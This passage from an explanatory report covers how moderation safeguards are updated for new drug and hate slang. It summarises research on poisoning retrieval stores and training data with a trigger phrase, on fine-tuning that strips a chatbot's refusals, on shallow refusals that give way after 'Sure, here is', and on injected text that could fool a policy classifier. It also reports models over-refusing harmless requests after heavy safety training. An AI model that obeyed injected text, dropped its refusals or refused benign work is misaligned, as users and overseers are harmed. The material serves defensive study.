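The same thing could happen with "popcorn". If the encoder places a coded advertisement near messages about cinemas, Class-RAG will fetch examples about cinemas, even though the library contains a correct entry for the drug. The error is easy to overlook because the operator can see the entry in the library.

Irrelevant examples can be worse than none. In Chen and colleagues' tests on I2P++, Class-RAG averaged 0.303 with no examples and 0.235 with four from the old CoPro library. Those examples were unhelpful because the library was unsuitable, but an outdated encoder can retrieve the same kind of examples.

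Ko and colleagues propose a way to detect documents that an encoder handles poorly before anyone searches for them. Their program treats each document as a query, randomly hides parts of its representation and finds the documents that then seem most similar. It calculates how strongly the encoder's weights would have to change to separate those documents from slightly less similar ones. A large value suggests that the encoder doesn't represent the document reliably. With the BGE encoder, the average retrieval score was 73.5 for all documents and 65.0 for flagged documents.

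The tests covered changes of subject, such as from finance to medicine, but not slang. The method could still help an operator decide when to replace an encoder. Replacing an encoder is much slower than adding an entry because the operator has to recalculate every embedding in the library. In a system like CaseLaw, the operator would also have to reset the thresholds, since a new encoder produces different similarity scores.

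A simpler precaution is to search for exact words as well as similar meanings. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested encoders on short searches of image captions and found that even the largest sometimes missed captions containing the search term. A keyword search found them. The encoders still performed better overall, so the two methods complement each other. A keyword search for "popcorn" would find the drug entry regardless of what the encoder had learned, although it would miss a respelling.

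### Planted entries

An attacker who can write to the store can change a safeguard's decisions without access to its model. *RAGuard* (2026), which describes a defence for retrieval systems, lists user submissions, wiki edits and crawled web pages as ways to get text into such a store. Maintainers of slang lexicons use the same kinds of source, such as Wiktionary and Urban Dictionary. An attacker targeting a system like SeTox might publish pages that give a code word an innocent meaning and try to get them onto the first page of search results.

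RAGuard defends against false factual claims. Its evaluation does not cover documents that contain hidden instructions for the model or attacks that bury relevant entries under irrelevant ones, both of which could affect a slang store.

The evidence on how well poisoning works is mixed. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested attacks on systems that answer factual questions. On one set of questions, six of the attacks succeeded no more than 10% of the time, even without a defence. Defences also had drawbacks. Under an attack that never succeeded on undefended systems, a defence called TrustRAG reduced the share of correct answers from 97% to 71%. A slang store may be easier to poison, because a new term might have only one or two genuine entries alongside a false one.

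In the reversed-label experiment, Class-RAG readily switched to classifying safe prompts as unsafe. This suggests that an attacker could probably get innocent messages blocked by planting entries labelled unsafe, for instance to silence a community by making its ordinary vocabulary look harmful. The experiment also suggests that getting drug advertisements through by planting entries labelled safe would be harder, at least for drugs the model already recognises. This second attack might be easier with a new code word, because the model has learned nothing about the word that would contradict the false label.

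Human review reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Lu and colleagues add a batch of cases to CaseLaw's library if reviewers agree with at least 95% of the labels they sample, so a batch of 1,000 could pass with about 50 wrong labels. Liartis and colleagues had experts review all the Greek entries but only 10% of the English and French ones. The experts were satisfied with over 90% of that sample, and most of the rest needed only minor corrections.

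### Retrieved text that changes the verdict

Adding accurate, harmless text to a safeguard's input can change its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two open-weight OpenAI models on 6,795 harmful requests. Each safeguard judged every request twice, first on its own and then with five related Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24% of the requests.

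The safeguards also judged chatbots' answers with and without the passages that the chatbots had consulted. Including the passages changed the verdict in 8.4% of cases. The researchers checked a sample of 150 changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes, and adding more made little difference. The passages tended to push verdicts towards "safe". In a repeat of the test with harmless requests, most of the changes corrected false alarms. The researchers suggest that the safeguards may associate encyclopedic writing with harmless content. A glossary entry in a similar style could have the same effect on a message about drugs.

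Telling the safeguards to ignore the passages reduced the number of changed verdicts for most of them. But when they judged requests, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse in four of the five safeguards. Having the larger OpenAI model reason for longer reduced changes by only 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers.

These results don't transfer directly to Class-RAG or SeTox, whose developers trained them to use retrieved text. In She and colleagues' experiment, the passages were part of the text being judged, not labelled examples or definitions. The results are more relevant to an operator who adds a glossary to an existing safeguard without retraining it. That operator would need to test whether the definitions change verdicts on messages that contain no slang.

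Retrieved text can also make the main model more dangerous. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles containing the answers. The table gives the share each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Related documents without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% |
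| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% |

The share of answers that automated judges flagged as harmful was also highest when the documents contained the answer, though some correct answers were not harmful enough to flag. When given related documents without the answer, Qwen gave more flagged answers than it did with no documents, while Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many or fewer.

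A short definition of a drug's code name is probably less risky than a web page, because it is more like a related document than an answer. A web search for the name might return a page explaining where to buy the drug or how to make it. An operator can limit this risk by having a separate component run the search and pass only its verdict to the main model.

### A readable store that can leak

The entries in a lexicon or example library are in plain language, so they are easy to check and correct, but they are also useful to anyone who obtains a copy. A seller could see which code words are listed and choose others, and a newcomer could use the entries to learn a group's vocabulary. A library of real posts may also contain personal information about the people who wrote them.

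The evidence that such stores leak comes from other kinds of retrieval system. A 2024 study by Zeng and colleagues, cited by She and colleagues, found that these systems can reveal the contents of private databases. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite several studies of attacks that extract stored documents through a chatbot's answers.

The risk depends on what the system shows its users. A chatbot with a glossary in its prompt might repeat the definitions if a user finds the right way to ask. Liartis and colleagues' system gives written explanations based on its glossary, so a user could gradually learn what the glossary contains. Class-RAG produces only a probability, which reveals much less. Even so, people can submit different words to any safeguard and see which ones it blocks.

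Some developers publish their stores. Liartis and colleagues released their glossaries so that others could check and extend them. Publishing well-known insults does little harm because they are already in Wiktionary, but publishing a newly discovered drug code could prompt sellers to replace it.

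## Updating by further fine-tuning

An operator can also train a new term into a model's weights. The model then doesn't have to look the term up for each decision, and there is no readable list for a seller to copy. But nobody can inspect or delete individual terms afterwards.

Training works by many small corrections. A program compares the model's output for an example with the desired output, expresses the error as a number called the loss, and changes the weights to reduce it:

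*θ*(new) = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the weights, ∇*L*(*θ*) is how the loss changes as each weight changes, and *η* sets the size of the step. A model uses many of the same weights for every text, so training it that "bars" can mean alprazolam pills also slightly changes how it processes sentences about pubs, and perhaps how it answers requests unrelated to drugs.

Developers can update a model in three ways, which apply somewhat differently to a classifier and to a main model that has to refuse.

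| Procedure | Classifier | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training on recent unlabelled text | Learns to predict hidden words in new posts, then learns from labelled posts | Learns to predict the next word in new posts |
| Fine-tuning on newly labelled cases | Learns from new posts marked harmful or harmless | Learns from new requests paired with a refusal or a helpful answer |
| Full retraining on old and new data | Starts again from a general language model, using all the labelled posts | Repeats the later stages of training, with new cases mixed into the old ones |

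Unlabelled text is easy to collect because nobody has to judge it. A model could learn from enough forum posts that "bars" are something people swallow, but not that it should refuse a request for them. It learns that from labelled cases, which someone has to find and confirm first.

### Recent text compared with recent labels

Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, measured how much each kind of data helps. For each of the 36 months from March 2017 to February 2020, they collected one million unlabelled Reddit comments from two news forums and 25,000 comments from five political forums, each labelled with its forum. The model, BERT, had to predict which of the five political forums a comment came from. Random guessing would give an F1 of about 20 on a scale from 0 to 100.

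The researchers varied whether the unlabelled comments and the labels came from the same month as the test or from all 36 months. The table gives the average F1 over the monthly tests.

| Labels | Unlabelled comments | F1 with 2,000 labels | F1 with 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months | None | 35.95 | 43.21 |
| All months | All months | 39.11 | 43.84 |
| All months | Test month | 39.01 | 43.81 |
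| Test month | None | 37.59 | 45.41 |
| Test month | All months | 40.19 | 46.02 |
| Test month | Test month | 40.38 | 46.12 |

Unlabelled comments helped, especially when labels were scarce, but whether they were recent made almost no difference. With 20,000 labels, replacing mixed unlabelled comments with ones from the test month changed F1 by −0.03 or +0.10. Without unlabelled comments, taking the labels from the test month raised F1 by 2.2 points, a relative gain of 5.09%.

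An operator can't get that full gain, because a month's labels aren't available until the month begins. When Röttger and Pierrehumbert tested models on the month after the one their labels came from, the average gain over mixed labels was 1.11%. But the mixed labels came from the whole three years, including the test month and later months, so this comparison understates the advantage of fresh labels over old ones. The models also did better on months before their training data than on months after it.

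Training on recent comments did make BERT better at predicting hidden words from the same month. Names made up less than 5% of the hidden words but accounted for 37% of the improvement, and the largest gains among them were on names in the news. "Kavanaugh", for example, appeared in 67 of the 5,000 test comments from October 2018, when the US Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court. But people on all five forums were discussing him, so knowing the name didn't help BERT tell the forums apart. About two thirds of the words or word parts behind the largest improvements in names appeared on more than one forum in the month concerned.

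In *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, the doctoral thesis that extends this work, Röttger (2023) expects recent text to help more when a new word occurs mainly in one class. The thesis gives the example of "Kungflu", a slur from the coronavirus pandemic that appears mostly in hateful posts. A coined name for a drug would fit this description, but "popcorn" would not, because most people who write it mean the snack.

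The thesis also reports a direct test of hate speech detection on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Each monthly test set had 389 posts, about 33 of them hateful, and the results were too erratic to interpret. The evidence against relying on recent unlabelled text therefore comes from predicting political forums, not from detecting harm.

Training on recent labels took little time. Adapting BERT to a million comments took about three hours on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning it on 20,000 labelled comments took about 15 minutes. The experiment needed no human labelling because Reddit records the forum of each comment. Labels for drug or extremist slang are harder to get because they require people with specialist knowledge.

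### Retraining on everything

Full retraining keeps the old examples and adds new ones. *Human-in-the-Loop Hate Speech Classification in a Multilingual Context* (Kotarcic, Hangartner and colleagues, 2022) used this method to maintain a classifier for Swiss newspaper comments and tweets in German and French. The classifier labelled new texts, people confirmed or corrected those labels, and a program added equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts to the training set before retraining. The team repeated this every week while building the classifier.

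To see how the classifier's performance changed over time, the researchers trained versions of it on comments up to different dates. They tested each version on held-out comments from its training period and on later comments.

| Training comments | Later test comments | F1, same period | F1, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2019 | July 2019 to July 2021 | 74.5 | 51.5 |
| January to December 2019 | January 2020 to July 2021 | 79.5 | 60.0 |
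| January 2019 to June 2020 | July 2020 to July 2021 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| January 2019 to December 2020 | January to July 2021 | 79.6 | 77.2 |
| January 2019 to June 2021 | July 2021 | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| January 2019 to July 2021 | January to March 2022 | 79.8 | 65.5 |

Kotarcic and colleagues emphasise the last row, where a gap of almost six months came with a loss of 14.3 points. Time alone can't explain this, since the version trained on data up to June 2020 lost only half a point over the following 13 months. The two versions with the largest losses on the 2019–2021 comments had no training data from the pandemic, which fits Justen and colleagues' results. The tests may also have differed in difficulty. Training on one newspaper's comments and testing on tweets led to a loss of 14.2 points, about the same as the loss over the six-month gap.

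The results still support retraining after a major change in what people discuss, as Kotarcic and colleagues recommend. They expect a mature classifier to need retraining less often than theirs did during development. Each round took about eight hours on 16 graphics processors, sometimes after a wait of up to a week for the shared computers, and the work grew with the training set. *AI technology to fight Online Harassment faster* describes a comparison by the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in which a specialised chip cut training time to a quarter, though it took considerable effort to set up.

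The Swiss team's method of collecting labels could miss new slang. Its app ranks texts by the classifier's estimate of how likely they are to be hateful. Reviewers who start at the top mostly see texts that the classifier already detects, while a post with an unfamiliar code word may sit near the bottom and never get a label. Further fine-tuning would then improve the classifier on the kinds of text it already handles well. To avoid this, an operator could also send reviewers a random sample of texts and the candidates from searches for new terms.

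Old examples remain useful for coverage. *ParsHate* (2026), a study of Persian hate speech from 2013 to 2022, compared a model trained on posts from 2020 to early 2023 with models trained on all the years. Training on all the years gave steadier results, mainly because the models did better on the early posts. This matters to an operator if old slang is still in use. Labelled examples can also help current types of model. Without training on the task, GPT-5 had an F1 of 68.0, Gemma 3 had 53.2 and Llama 3 had 49.9, but the two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, improved greatly after fine-tuning.

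### Forgetting

Training only on new examples takes less computing than full retraining, but it can make the model forget what it learned earlier. A change that helps the model with this month's terms can make it worse at last year's, and nothing in the new data would correct that. Researchers call a severe loss "catastrophic forgetting".

Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning*, built a benchmark of 84 related tasks, such as detecting sexism or personal attacks, to study this problem. A model learns some of the tasks one after another. The researchers score it on each task immediately after it learns the task and again at the end of the sequence. The average difference between the two scores measures forgetting:

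Forgetting = (1/*N*) Σ (*S*ᵢ,ᵢ − *S*ɴ,ᵢ)

Here *S*ᵢ,ᵢ is the score on task *i* just after learning it, and *S*ɴ,ᵢ is the score on the same task after all *N* tasks. If a classifier scored 0.90 on heroin slang just after learning it and 0.75 after nine further updates (both figures are invented), forgetting on that task would be 0.15. An operator who tested each update only on new terms would miss this drop.

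**Replaying old examples** is the simplest remedy. The developer mixes a sample of old cases into each update, and the program minimises a combined loss:

*L* = *L*(new) + *λ* × *L*(old)

The number *λ* determines how much the old cases count. Full retraining is the extreme version, in which the developer replays everything.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Learning of Hate Speech Classification on Social Media*, studied which old examples to keep when only a few can be stored. They used tweets from the accounts of 42 hate groups, divided into 15 ideologies such as neo-Nazi and anti-immigration. They trained a model on one ideology at a time, starting with the one whose first tweet was earliest, to identify which group had posted each tweet. The ideologies shared few characteristic words, so the vocabulary changed suddenly with each new task.

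Their program divides a memory of *M* tweets equally among the *t* tasks learned so far, so each task keeps *M*/*t* tweets. With room for 1,500 tweets (an invented figure), each task would keep 500 after three tasks but only 100 after 15. Qian and colleagues warn that a model can simply memorise such a small sample. Their program therefore also stores the model's internal representation of each tweet, in the form of a probability distribution, and penalises later changes to it:

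*L* = *L*(new) + Σ KL(*q*(now) ‖ *q*(then))

The sum covers the stored tweets, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. If an update leaves a tweet's representation unchanged, that tweet adds nothing to the loss.

The method had higher average F1 scores than the usual remedies, which still left models forgetting a great deal on these tasks. However, the model only had to tell hate groups apart, whereas a safeguard must separate hateful tweets from harmless ones. The program also selects tweets that resemble many others, so it would tend to discard those containing a rare code word. To prevent this, an operator could keep at least one example of each confirmed term, even if it is atypical.

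**Penalising changes to important weights** requires no old examples during the update. Qian and colleagues describe the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, which slows learning in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Its loss is

*L* = *L*(new) + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

where *θ*ᵢ* is a weight's value before the update and *F*ᵢ estimates its importance to earlier tasks. Suppose two weights each move by 0.2 and *λ* is 1. A weight with an importance of 10 adds 0.2 to the loss, while one with an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.002. The program will therefore tend to store the new knowledge in the less important weights. The developer has to choose *λ*, and a value that protects old knowledge too strongly can stop the model from learning new terms.

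**Training small add-on modules** leaves the original weights alone. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form, the program keeps a table of weights *W* fixed and learns two much smaller tables whose product it adds:

*W*(new) = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the module contains 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The operator can restore the original model exactly by removing the module, but while the module is active it can change any of the model's behaviour, including its refusals. If each update had a separate module, the modules would also accumulate, a problem that Qian and colleagues note for methods that enlarge the model with every task.

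### Training on attacks

Developers sometimes try to prepare a model for future evasion by training it on altered texts that fooled it. In *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, Omar and Mohaisen (2022) tested how well this training carries over to other data. They attacked three classifiers with a program that replaces important words with similar ones until the classifier makes a mistake. They then retrained the classifiers on altered tweets from a dataset about irony and attacked them again, using that dataset and two others. The table gives accuracy under attack before and after retraining.

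| Classifier | Irony | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 14.9%, 70.1% | 12.0%, 18.9% | 6.8%, 12.9% |
| BERT | 12.7%, 78.4% | 13.4%, 21.7% | 8.0%, 16.7% |
| CNERG | 11.0%, 63.0% | 11.9%, 17.5% | 4.6%, 11.8% |

The training worked well on the dataset it came from but helped very little on the others. Accuracy under attack rose in every case, so these figures don't show forgetting, despite the paper's title. They show that robustness learned from one kind of text may not transfer to another. A classifier trained on disguised drug advertisements might still miss the same disguises in fraud posts, although this experiment used synonyms rather than slang.

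Such training also does not necessarily prepare a model for later language, since people who try to fool a classifier can use only the words they know at the time. It brought no improvement on the dated posts in Di Bonaventura and colleagues' tests.

### Weakened refusals in a main model

Refusing harmful requests is the most important ability to protect when fine-tuning a chatbot. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that even harmless training could weaken it. They fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them harmful requests. The share that received fully harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for a version of Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a deliberate attack, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only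 ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals, at a cost of less than $0.20.

Fine-tuning may weaken refusals because they depend heavily on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changed the first few words of the models' answers. Once an answer had begun "Sure, here is", the model usually continued. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to begin helpfully, which can undo the safety training. Limiting how far fine-tuning could change the opening words preserved more of the refusals.

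The way a developer teaches slang should therefore affect the risk. Drug-forum posts contain no refusals, and continued training on them rewards the model for writing like the forum's members. Fine-tuning on requests paired with refusals reduces the risk, at least for the topics it covers. Replay also helps. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, made models much safer by adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training set, to ordinary instructions.

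The size of the damage from any particular update is hard to predict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure could produce surprisingly different safety scores. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were also released in 2023, so their percentages are evidence that the problem exists but a poor estimate of its size in a current model.

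### Refusing too much

Bianchi and colleagues also found that too many safety examples in the training made their models refuse harmless requests that superficially resembled dangerous ones. Slang makes this mistake especially likely because most code words also have an innocent meaning. If every training example with "bars" ends in a refusal, the model can reduce its loss by refusing whenever the word appears, including when someone asks what time the bars close. The update therefore needs harmless requests that use the same word, paired with helpful answers.

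Such pairs make the task harder. When Kotarcic and colleagues labelled toxic comments that were not hate speech as harmless, their classifier had an F1 of 71.8, compared with 79.2 when they labelled these comments as hate speech and 79.8 when they left them out. The test labels changed with the training labels, so the lower score shows how much harder it is to separate hateful comments from similar ones than from ordinary conversation. It doesn't mean that the classifier was worse at finding hate speech. An operator who removes the difficult cases from both training and testing will get a better score, but won't learn how the safeguard treats them.

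### Poisoned training examples

Someone who can influence the training data can teach the model a false meaning. A drug seller might submit many innocent-looking posts that use a new code word, so that reviewers label the word harmless. Planted entries in a retrieval library pose a similar danger, but an operator can delete them. A false meaning learned in training is spread across the model's weights, so the safest correction is to return to an earlier version of the model and repeat the update without the bad data.

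The number of planted examples may matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 planted documents were enough to make any of them produce nonsense after a trigger phrase, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, so adding more clean examples is weak protection.

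Attackers choose a rare string as a trigger phrase, so ordinary text contains nothing to contradict what the model learns about it. The same is true of a newly coined drug name. Changing the meaning of a common word would probably take more examples, because the clean data would contain many uses with its usual meaning.

Reviewers can catch some mislabelling if more than one person checks each label. In the Swiss project, trained students and volunteers labelled most texts only once, though the team measured agreement on a shared subset and met every two weeks to discuss unclear cases. These checks may be enough to find honest misunderstandings, but a volunteer who deliberately mislabelled posts containing a particular word could more easily escape notice, since few of those posts would be in the shared subset.

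### Whether teaching slang helps the people who use it

A main model that understands drug slang can refuse a coded request, but it could also write a convincing advertisement, translate a seller's code for a newcomer or suggest new code words. GPT-3 could already list hundreds of real names for fentanyl in Carpenter and Altman's study. If later fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, the model will still know the slang. On this view, developers should leave such material out of the main model's training data.

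The opposing argument is that withholding slang from a model provides little safety. A model that can't recognize the drug sense of "bars" can't refuse a request because of it, and may answer helpfully if it treats the request as innocent. The people who use the slang already know what it means, and much of it is in public glossaries. Parents, doctors and moderators may not know it and have good reasons to ask.

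In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered different amounts of toxic text from the data used to train small language models. Models trained on less of it produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. The study covered general toxicity in models trained from scratch, so the size of this trade-off when fine-tuning on a few hundred slang terms is unknown.

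The risk probably depends more on the form of the training data than on the terms themselves. A definition of "bars" is almost no use to a seller, but thousands of raw advertisements would teach a model how sellers set prices, reassure customers and arrange deliveries. A developer could train the main model on short definitions and examples of refusals, and use the advertisements only to train a classifier that outputs nothing but a score. A seller who obtained a stolen copy of the classifier could use it to test new wording, but not to write advertisements.

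## Updating a separate classifier

A separate classifier can check the user's message before the main model answers, the answer before the user sees it, or both. If it classifies a text as harmful, the system blocks the text or sends it for closer review. Updating the classifier doesn't change the main model's weights, so an update can't weaken the refusals the main model learned in training.

A classifier that checks the main model's answers can catch some requests whose slang it doesn't recognize. Suppose a user asks for an advertisement for "bars", which can mean alprazolam (Xanax) pills. A classifier that doesn't recognize the drug sense may treat the request as being about chocolate. If the main model does recognize it, its answer may mention Xanax by name, and a classifier that checks answers can catch that. This protection fails if the user asks the main model to use only the code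 word.

### Keyword lists and their upkeep

A keyword list is the simplest separate classifier. Its maintainers update it by adding a line, which takes effect from the next message, and anyone with access to the list can see which entry caused a flag. An entry can also be a pattern, such as one that matches incel words ending in "-cel".

The DEA publishes its list of drug slang, but platforms often keep their own. Two companies described theirs to Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, and Ofcom withheld their names. One adds terms as it learns of new harms, and the other reviews its keywords when new patterns emerge.

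Ofcom considered making such lists a standard measure against fraud. In November 2023 it proposed that large services with a medium or high risk of fraud scan public posts for keywords that criminals use to sell "articles for use in frauds", such as stolen financial credentials. Services could write their own lists or obtain them from others, but would have to test them and update them at least every six months. Ofcom's *Volume 2 service design and user choice*, published in December 2024, sets out the responses and the decision.

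Several respondents objected to the six-month interval. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, warned that services might not address problems early enough. Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, said that success depended on knowing which terms criminals were currently using. Others objected to keyword lists in general. Reddit said that compiling them by hand doesn't scale and risks many false alarms. Some respondents feared that services would do the minimum needed to comply and stop investing in better tools.

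The earlier half-life arithmetic shows how much the review interval could matter. Suppose a list covers 90% of mentions after each review and then loses 5% of its remaining coverage each month (both figures are invented). With reviews every six months, coverage would fall to 66% before the next review and average 77%. Monthly reviews would raise the average to 88%. Nobody has measured the real rate of loss for fraud terms, so Ofcom had no firm basis for choosing six months or any other interval.

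Ofcom decided not to proceed with the measure "now", citing the concerns about effectiveness and its preference for working on a broader proposal for automated detection. However, it noted that nobody had provided evidence that keyword lists were entirely unusable for this purpose, and some respondents considered them useful in combination with other tools.

In the same document, Ofcom kept a measure that uses lists of web addresses known to contain child sexual abuse material. One respondent said that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that maintains such a list, reviews and updates it twice a day. The measure requires the list's supplier to check each address before adding it and to remove addresses that no longer qualify. Both the supplier and the platform must protect the list from unauthorised access. These rules would also suit a list of code words, since sellers who saw it could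 use it to choose replacements.

Ofcom expects direct matching of addresses to be highly accurate if the list is accurate. Matching code words would not be highly accurate even with an accurate list, because most of them also have innocent meanings.

Ofcom returned to fraud detection in 2025, when it proposed that certain larger platforms investigate which detection tools were available and suitable, as SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* explains. The law firm Bates Wells noted that the tools to consider included AI classifiers and keyword detection. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published in November, announced measures mainly against child sexual abuse and terrorism content. It left technology for detecting "a broader range of harms" to another consultation in spring 2027. Ofcom also planned a separate consultation on detecting fraudulent advertising.

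### Classifiers that apply a written policy

A language model can read a policy and a message and decide whether the message breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models of this kind, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI made them by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models to reason from whatever policy an operator supplies.

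The operator adds a term by editing the policy. A new entry might read: "'Bars' can mean alprazolam pills. Flag offers to sell them. Do not flag pubs or metal rods." The model applies the revised policy to the next message without retraining. Unlike a keyword list, the model can use the rest of the sentence to choose between the meanings.

The model must process the whole policy with every message. If the policy included, say, a thousand entries of 20 words each, the model would process 20,000 words to judge a one-line post. An operator with a large lexicon would therefore again need retrieval to select the matching entries.

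OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI says updating a policy in Safety Reasoner takes less time than retraining a classifier, but does not say how long either takes.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models on three tests. In the first, a model received several policies at once and had to judge a text correctly under all of them. The other two used OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to a chatbot.

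| Model | Correct on all policies | F1, moderation dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because one mistake counts as a complete failure. In a hypothetical case with five policies and independent errors, a model that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. The extra training raised the first-column score by 13.8 percentage points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one.

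None of these tests measured the effect of adding a new term to a policy. To measure it, OpenAI would have had to run the models on messages containing the term before and after adding it. The results show that the models can apply written policies, so they can probably use a definition of a new code word, but the results don't show how reliably they would do so.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than policy-based models, and that policy-based models are slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

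The model's written reasoning may also include policy language that isn't in the operator's policy, so a reviewer can't rely on that reasoning to confirm that the model applied a new entry correctly.

The safeguard models may also be vulnerable to instructions in the messages they classify. In a chat test, users tried to make the models say "access granted" when the operator had forbidden it. The larger safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both somewhat less often than the gpt-oss models they were made from. OpenAI considers this less important for models that it intends for internal use, but a classifier has to process text written by people who want to evade it. A seller, for example, could add a sentence to an advertisement claiming that it complies with the policy. The test did not cover classification, so it doesn't show how often this would work.

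### A fast check before a slow one

To reduce the cost, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. If the small classifier costs 1 unit per message, the reasoning model costs 100, and the small classifier passes on 5% of messages (all invented figures), the average cost is

1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units

instead of 100. The saving depends on the small classifier recognising which messages need a closer look. The recall of the whole system is

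*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂

Here *r*₁ is the share of harmful messages that the first classifier passes on, and *r*₂ is the share of those that the second catches. Suppose the first passes on only 30% of harmful messages that use a new code word. Adding the word to the policy might raise *r*₂ from 60% to 95%, but the system's recall would rise only from 18% to 28.5%. The operator would also have to update the first classifier, which may mean retraining it.

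OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner without making the user wait for its result, so some harmful text may reach the user before the system intervenes.

### Training a classifier from written rules

An operator can also use written rules to produce training examples. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, work this way. The "constitution" is a list of the kinds of content that the classifiers should allow or block. A rule change becomes a new classifier in four steps:

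1. The developers edit the constitution.
2. A language model writes requests and answers that illustrate each kind of allowed and forbidden content.
3. A program varies these examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known attacks.
4. The developers train classifiers on the results, one for users' messages and one for the main model's answers.

The finished classifiers don't use the constitution to classify a message, so adding a term requires new examples, more training and new tests. A policy-based model needs only an edit to its policy and new tests. But with the classifiers, developers don't have to send a long policy with every message or wait until they have collected thousands of real messages.

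The language model that writes the examples has a training cutoff too. If the constitution has only a general rule against drug sales, the model will illustrate it with slang from its training data. The developers have to add a new code word to the constitution, with its meaning and examples of its coded and innocent uses.

Sharma and colleagues reported that running the classifiers required 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of real traffic. These figures don't cover the work of changing a rule. The classifiers also targeted information about weapons, so the figures may not hold for drug slang. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a lightweight first check and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing power. It uses about one-fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier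 that examines every exchange in full.

### Summarising content before applying the policy

Another design splits the classifier itself into two models. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system developed at Meta to detect misleading advertisements, defined as those that link to a page that doesn't deliver what the ad promises.

A content model examines the advertisement's text, images and video, and the linked page, then writes a summary of 200 to 400 words for each of the two. A policy model uses only these summaries and the policy to decide whether the advertisement is misleading. In principle, a change of policy requires retraining only the policy model, which handles text alone. Ahmed and colleagues say that retraining a system that handles text, images and video together typically takes weeks, including collecting and labelling data.

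The two models train in turns. The policy model first learns from the summaries. The content model then writes 16 versions of each summary and is rewarded for those that lead the policy model to the right verdict. This teaches the content model to include details that matter to the policy. A third model adds invented summaries, including misleading versions of honest advertisements.

The researchers trained the system on about 120,000 advertisements, most of which a larger model had labelled, and tested it on about 2,000 whose labels experts had corrected. The table converts some of their results into the share of misleading advertisements caught and the share of honest ones wrongly flagged.

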